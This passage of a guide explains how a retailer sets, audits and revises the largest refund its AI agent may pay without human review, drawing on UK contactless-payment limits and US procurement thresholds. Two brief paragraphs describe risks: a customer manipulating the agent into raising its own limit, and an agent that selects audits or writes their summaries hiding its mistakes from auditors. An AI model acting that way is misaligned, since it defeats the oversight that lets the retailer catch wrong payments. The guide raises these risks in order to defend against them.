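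Staff should know that tests exist and hear how they did on them. In the programming experiment, participants saw their results after the first three tasks. They resolved 28% of the hidden errors in those tasks and 51% in the next three. Practice may explain part of that improvement.

Jarmak notes that reviewers can look ineffective because the interface hid the evidence they needed, so a missed test isn't necessarily the reviewer's fault. If every reviewer misses the same forged receipt, the retailer should first check whether the screen shows the receipt at a readable size. If one reviewer misses errors that everyone else catches, that person may need training or fewer cases.

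## Changing the threshold over time

The retailer regularly updates its estimates of the agent's error rate and the reviewers' catch rate, using audits and planted tests. A $200 limit that suited last year's estimates may not suit this year's, so someone has to decide when new evidence justifies changing the limit.

### A setting with an owner and a review date

Changing the number in the gate takes a few seconds, which makes it easy to change without a good reason. The retailer can guard against this by treating the threshold as a versioned setting, where each change creates a new entry and the old entries stay on file. An entry might look like this:

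```
Setting:         largest refund the agent may pay alone
Version:         4
Value:           $200 (version 3: $100)
In force from:   1 March 2026
Owner:           finance director
Proposed by:     refund manager
Reason:          2% error rate in an audit of 2,000 refunds;
                 break-even $250, rounded down
Valid for:       agent release 12 (model, instructions, tools)
Review by:       1 September 2026
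If not renewed:  return to $100
```

Auditors need the old versions. A $150 refund made in February without approval was a breach under version 3, even though version 4 would allow it. The gate should therefore log the version number with every decision.

A new limit should apply only to new proposals. If raising it also released refunds already on hold, someone could empty the review queue by raising the limit for a minute and lowering it.

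The last line of the entry returns the gate to $100 if nobody renews the limit by September, so a forgotten review leads to extra work rather than extra losses. That work could overwhelm the team, so the owner should get a reminder several weeks earlier.

### Who may change it

The finance director owns the limit and decides on changes, which the refund manager proposes because they know the cases best. The manager tends to favor a higher limit because it shortens the queue the same day, while the losses appear months later in the finance department's accounts. The finance director tends to keep the limit low, since slow refunds hurt customers more than they hurt the finance department. Whoever handles complaints should therefore comment on each proposal.

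Lowering the limit should be easier than raising it, since a late refund is easier to correct than a wrong payment. Any of these three people could be allowed to lower it alone when they suspect fraud, provided the owner confirms the change within a week.

The agent must not be able to change the limit. Otherwise a customer could manipulate it into raising the limit to $1,000 and then paying a false $900 claim, which the gate would approve because it was within the new limit. Neither the agent's credentials nor those of the retailer's other agents should work on the settings system. A coding agent that maintains the gate's software might also change the limit while fixing an unrelated bug, so a person should approve every change to the file that contains the limit.

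An agent could also affect the limit indirectly, through the audit evidence. If it picks the refunds to audit or writes the summaries that the auditors read, they may never see its mistakes. The auditors should draw a random sample from the payment system and check the original documents.

### Evidence for raising the limit

Suppose the refund manager proposes a $500 limit. According to the break-even formula, this makes sense if the agent wrongly pays no more than 1% of refunds of about that size.

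One source of evidence is a trial run, in which the agent proposes and people decide. The retailer already has one, because a person decides every refund above $200. But reviewers miss some errors, which makes the agent look more accurate than it is. If they catch 80% of wrong payments, an agent with a 2% error rate appears to have a 1.6% rate. For a fair trial, reviewers should decide a sample of cases before they see what the agent proposed, and a senior colleague should settle any disagreements.

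Refunds below the threshold need random audits because nobody has looked at them. A simple random sample of 300 would include about 220 refunds under $50, so the retailer should sample more of the larger ones.

A clean audit doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. A shortcut called the rule of three gives the highest rate that is still plausible after an audit with no errors:

```
highest plausible error rate = 3 / number of cases checked
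```

If an agent makes no errors in 300 cases, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%. An agent with a 1% error rate would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of getting 300 cases in a row right, and an agent with a higher error rate would have a smaller chance.

An audit that finds errors can still support the higher limit, but it has to be larger:

| Errors found | Cases needed to put the rate below 1% |
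|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 1 | 475 |
| 2 | 630 |
| 3 | 775 |

The retailer will often need one of the larger samples. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5%, which is easily low enough for a $500 limit, would get through 300 cases without an error only 22% of the time. The retailer should choose the sample size before it starts, because adding cases until the result is good enough gives a bad agent several chances to pass.

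Auditors miss errors too. If they find only 80% of them, 300 clean cases put the true rate below about 1.25%, not 1%.

Higher limits need much more evidence, because doubling the limit doubles the number of clean cases required:

| Proposed limit | Highest error rate | Clean cases needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1% | 300 | 10 days |
| $1,000 | 0.5% | 600 | 20 days |
| $2,000 | 0.25% | 1,200 | 12 months |

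The times for $500 and $1,000 assume that all 900 monthly refunds between $200 and $1,000 count as evidence. Above $1,000 the retailer has only 100 cases a month, so it has the least evidence where each mistake costs the most. A single error would extend the 12 months needed there to about 19, and by then the retailer would probably have replaced the model. Reviewing all 100 refunds costs $400 a month, so the retailer has little reason to stop.

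The rule of three also assumes that future cases will resemble the audited ones. If all three hundred audited claims were honest, the audit did not test how the agent would handle a forged receipt.

Raising the limit also ends the reviews that justified raising it. If the retailer raises the limit from $200 to $500, nobody reviews refunds between those amounts any more, and the retailer would not notice if the agent got worse at handling them. It could raise the limit to $300 first and keep sending a random tenth of the newly exempt refunds to a reviewer.

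### Reasons to lower it

A rise in losses is the most obvious reason to change the threshold, but the retailer has to check what caused it. If losses doubled only because the number of requests doubled, the break-even is still $250, though total losses may now be more than the board accepts. If losses doubled while the number of requests stayed steady, the agent or the claims have changed, and the break-even has probably fallen.

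A new kind of fraud may need a narrower response than lowering the whole limit. If a gang is sending forged photographs of cracked phone screens, the retailer can hold every claim for a cracked screen without changing the limit for other products, such as kettles. Lowering the whole limit makes more sense when losses are rising and nobody can yet describe the pattern.

A change to the agent or its inputs is a reason for caution even if nothing has gone wrong yet, because the error rate was measured before the change. The change may look minor. Someone might add "be generous to loyal customers" to the instructions, or the warehouse might start writing dates with the day first, causing the agent to read 4 May as 5 April and miscalculate the return window. Suppliers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the retailer should specify the exact version where the supplier allows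 it.

Before release, the retailer can run the new version on last month's reviewed refunds and compare its decisions with the known answers. This takes little effort, but old transcripts can't show how customers would have replied to different questions.

The next step could be to send a tenth of live requests to the new version, with a $50 limit, while the old version handles the rest at $200. The new version would receive about 17 refunds a day between $50 and $200 and send them all to a person. Reviewing 300 of them would take 18 days and cost $1,200. The reviews would add almost an hour and a half of work a day, so the refund team would need help.

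### Fixed triggers and judgement

The retailer could also decide in advance what will lower the limit. For example, it could set a rule that the limit drops to $100 the same day the audited error rate passes 4%.

The advantage of a fixed trigger is that people agree to it before they know when it will be inconvenient. A manager who has to decide afresh in December, with a three-day queue, will find reasons to wait for the next audit. But a trigger covers only the problems its author thought of. It can also fire after the cause is gone, for example when a developer has already fixed a bug. If the refund manager's staff classify the errors, they have a reason to record borderline cases as correct.

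A reasonable compromise is to let the trigger lower the limit automatically and allow the owner to reverse this with a written reason. The limit should never rise automatically, because a good audit result may only mean that the audit was too small to find problems.

The EU uses a fixed trigger for online payments, under which a provider loses its exemption after two quarters of excessive fraud. Under a similar UK rule, as described in the FCA's *Contactless Payment Limits* (2025), a provider whose fraud rate exceeds the reference rate must tell the regulator and stop using the exemption until the rate is back below it. That paper also raised the possibility of reference fraud rates for contactless cards, but the regulator later chose a rule that relies on judgement.

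### The UK contactless limit

A contactless limit is the largest payment a shopper can make by tapping a card without entering a PIN. MoneySavingExpert (2021) lists its successive levels in the UK:

| Year | Limit for one payment |
|---|---|
| 2007 | £10 |
| 2010 | £15 |
| 2012 | £20 |
| 2015 | £30 |
| 2020 | £45 |
| 2021 | £100 |

The UK's limit for one payment rose tenfold in 14 years, far more than inflation. The EU's limit has stayed at €50, or about £42, although the UK's rules come from the same EU law.

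In 2021 the regulator raised the cumulative limit on repeated payments from £130 to £300, according to DLA Piper (2021). A bank could choose to ask for a PIN either once the customer had spent £300 since last entering it or after five payments in a row. A thief with a stolen card could therefore spend up to £300 or up to £500, depending on which rule the card's bank applied.

People pay differently when a limit rises. The average contactless payment was £11.86 in September 2021, just before the limit rose from £45 to £100, and £15.30 in December, according to Credit Connect's *Contactless spend increases by 30% since new £100 limit was introduced* (2022). Christmas shopping may explain part of the increase. Still, a fraud rate measured under the old limit was based on a different set of payments.

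The FCA reconsidered the contactless limit in March 2025, after the Prime Minister asked regulators to do more for economic growth. Its reasons included inflation since 2021, better fraud detection and the spread of phone payments, which can exceed the limit because the phone checks the owner's fingerprint, face or PIN. One option was a £200 limit with a cumulative limit of £2,000. That would have doubled the largest single payment, but at a bank using the £300 cumulative limit, a thief could have spent nearly seven times as much before needing a PIN.

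The FCA received nearly 1,300 responses to its March paper, according to the FCA's *Proposed contactless changes could increase convenience for consumers* (2025), and 78% of the public respondents preferred to keep things as they were. The banks' trade body, UK Finance, also considered £100 appropriate and warned that a higher limit could encourage card theft while bringing little economic benefit. When the FCA consulted on a specific proposal that autumn, 84% of public respondents opposed it. Only 155 members of the public replied to that consultation, and people who choose to reply may not be typical, but the result was similar to the earlier one.

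The FCA went ahead. Since 19 March 2026, banks and other payment providers have been free to set their own contactless limits, or to have none, as long as they skip the PIN only for payments they have reasonably identified as low-risk. The FCA's *Handbook Notice No 136* (2025) acknowledges that the decision goes against most public opinion and gives the regulator's reasons:

- Most objectors assumed that banks would raise or remove their limits, but banks had indicated that they would probably leave them alone in the short term.
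- A bank may skip the PIN only when the risk is low.
- Banks still have to reimburse customers for unauthorised payments, with some exceptions, so they lose money if they set the limit too high.

The FCA made some concessions. It delayed the start by three months, strengthened its guidance on vulnerable customers, and told banks to consider letting customers set their own limits. Many respondents had asked for customer-set limits, although industry feedback suggests that fewer than 1% of customers who can set their own limit do so.

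The FCA's argument that banks will leave their limits alone is weak support for a rule meant to let banks change them. Fraud is unlikely to rise immediately if the limits stay the same, but because the FCA expected them to, it did not quantify the costs and benefits. There is therefore no estimate of what would happen if banks later raised their limits to £200. Emma Radmore (2025), in *FCA removes contactless limit requirement*, says that no one had asked for the change. The FCA's better argument is that banks can now respond to changes in prices and technology without waiting for a new regulation.

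Liability for fraud somewhat strengthens that argument. A bank that raises its limit pays for most of the resulting fraud, which is a reason to trust it with the decision. The retailer's refund manager is in a different position because the company, rather than the refund desk, bears the losses from a higher limit.

So far the banks have done what the FCA predicted. In March 2026 the consumer group Which? asked 13 banks and card companies, including Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds and Monzo, and none had immediate plans to raise or remove the £100 limit. UK Finance said this was because demand for a change was not widespread, according to City AM's *Banks keep £100 contactless limit despite new powers*. The average contactless payment is just under £18, so most shoppers rarely reach the limit.

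The new rule has no fixed trigger for lowering a limit. Under the FCA's guidance, a significant increase in a bank's contactless fraud rate "could indicate" that some of its payments weren't low-risk, but the guidance doesn't define "significant". The regulator will monitor fraud reports and step in where it sees a problem. This lets the regulator consider the cause of an increase, but a bank can't tell in advance how much fraud would lead the regulator to step in.

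Recent contactless fraud figures show why a numerical trigger would have been hard to set. Which? reported that fraud in the first half of 2025 was 27% higher than a year earlier, but Computer Weekly gives an 8% increase in losses for the whole year, to £46.8 million. If both figures measure losses, fraud in the second half was lower than a year earlier. A bank with a trigger based on six months of figures might have cut its limit just as fraud was easing.

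### Inflation

A fixed limit becomes stricter as prices rise. At 3% inflation, a $200 limit will be worth in ten years what about $149 is worth today. A coffee table that costs $160 now would cost $215 by then, and refunding it would require review even though the risk was the same.

US law requires most procurement thresholds set by Congress to be adjusted for consumer price inflation every five years, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The latest adjustment took effect on 1 October 2025 and raised the micro-purchase threshold, below which officials can usually buy without seeking competing quotes, from $10,000 to $15,000 (Federal Register, 2025). The simplified acquisition threshold, below which they can use shorter procedures, rose from $250,000 to $350,000. George Mason University's *FAROut September 15, 2025* (2025) explains that without such adjustments, more and more contracts would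 face paperwork never intended for them.

These increases are 50% and 40%, although both thresholds follow the same price index. Rounding probably explains part of the difference. The adjustment excludes some thresholds, such as the one in the Davis-Bacon Act, a law on construction workers' wages. The $10,000 threshold for US cash reports also has no regular adjustment.

The retailer shouldn't copy this method directly, because the retailer's own formula already accounts for inflation through the cost of a review. If that cost rises by 3% a year, from $4 to $5.38 after ten years, the break-even rises from $250 to $336, which is worth the same as $250 today. But if better software keeps the cost at $4, the break-even stays at $250, and a limit that followed consumer prices would needlessly let more wrong payments through. Recalculating the limit every year handles both cases. The board's $12,000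 monthly loss limit doesn't come from a formula like this, so the board has to update it separately.

### Quiet periods and forgotten limits

After a year without a serious loss, the refund manager will probably ask for a higher limit. The request will seem reasonable because reviewers have approved almost everything and customers have complained about the wait.

A year without a large loss is weak evidence that such losses are rare. In the earlier example, one wrong payment in 10,000 leads to a $500,000 loss. With the $200 threshold, the retailer makes about 4,600 wrong payments a year, so it has about a 63% chance of avoiding such a loss in any given year. By the rule of three, one year without a loss shows only that these losses follow fewer than about one wrong payment in 1,500. Showing that they are rarer than one in 10,000 would take 30,000 wrong payments without one, or about six and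 a half years.

Losses may also be low because of the limit itself. Which? reported that contactless fraud cost 1.2p per £100 spent in the first half of 2025, but the £100 limit was in force at the time, so the figure doesn't measure how much a thief would spend on a stolen card without a limit.

Small increases are easier to approve than large ones. If the retailer adds $50 after every quiet quarter, the limit doubles to $400 within a year, though nobody would have accepted $400 at the start. The finance director should compare each proposal with the last limit that an audit supported rather than with last quarter's.

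The opposite error is to leave the limit unchanged because a manager who raises it may be blamed for the next large loss, while nobody is blamed for unnecessary reviews. Suppose an upgrade cuts the agent's error rate to 0.5%, which raises the break-even to $1,000, but the limit stays at $200. The retailer then spends $3,600 a month on 900 reviews of refunds between $200 and $1,000 to prevent $1,440 in wrong payments, and about 895 customers a month wait for refunds the agent would have paid correctly.
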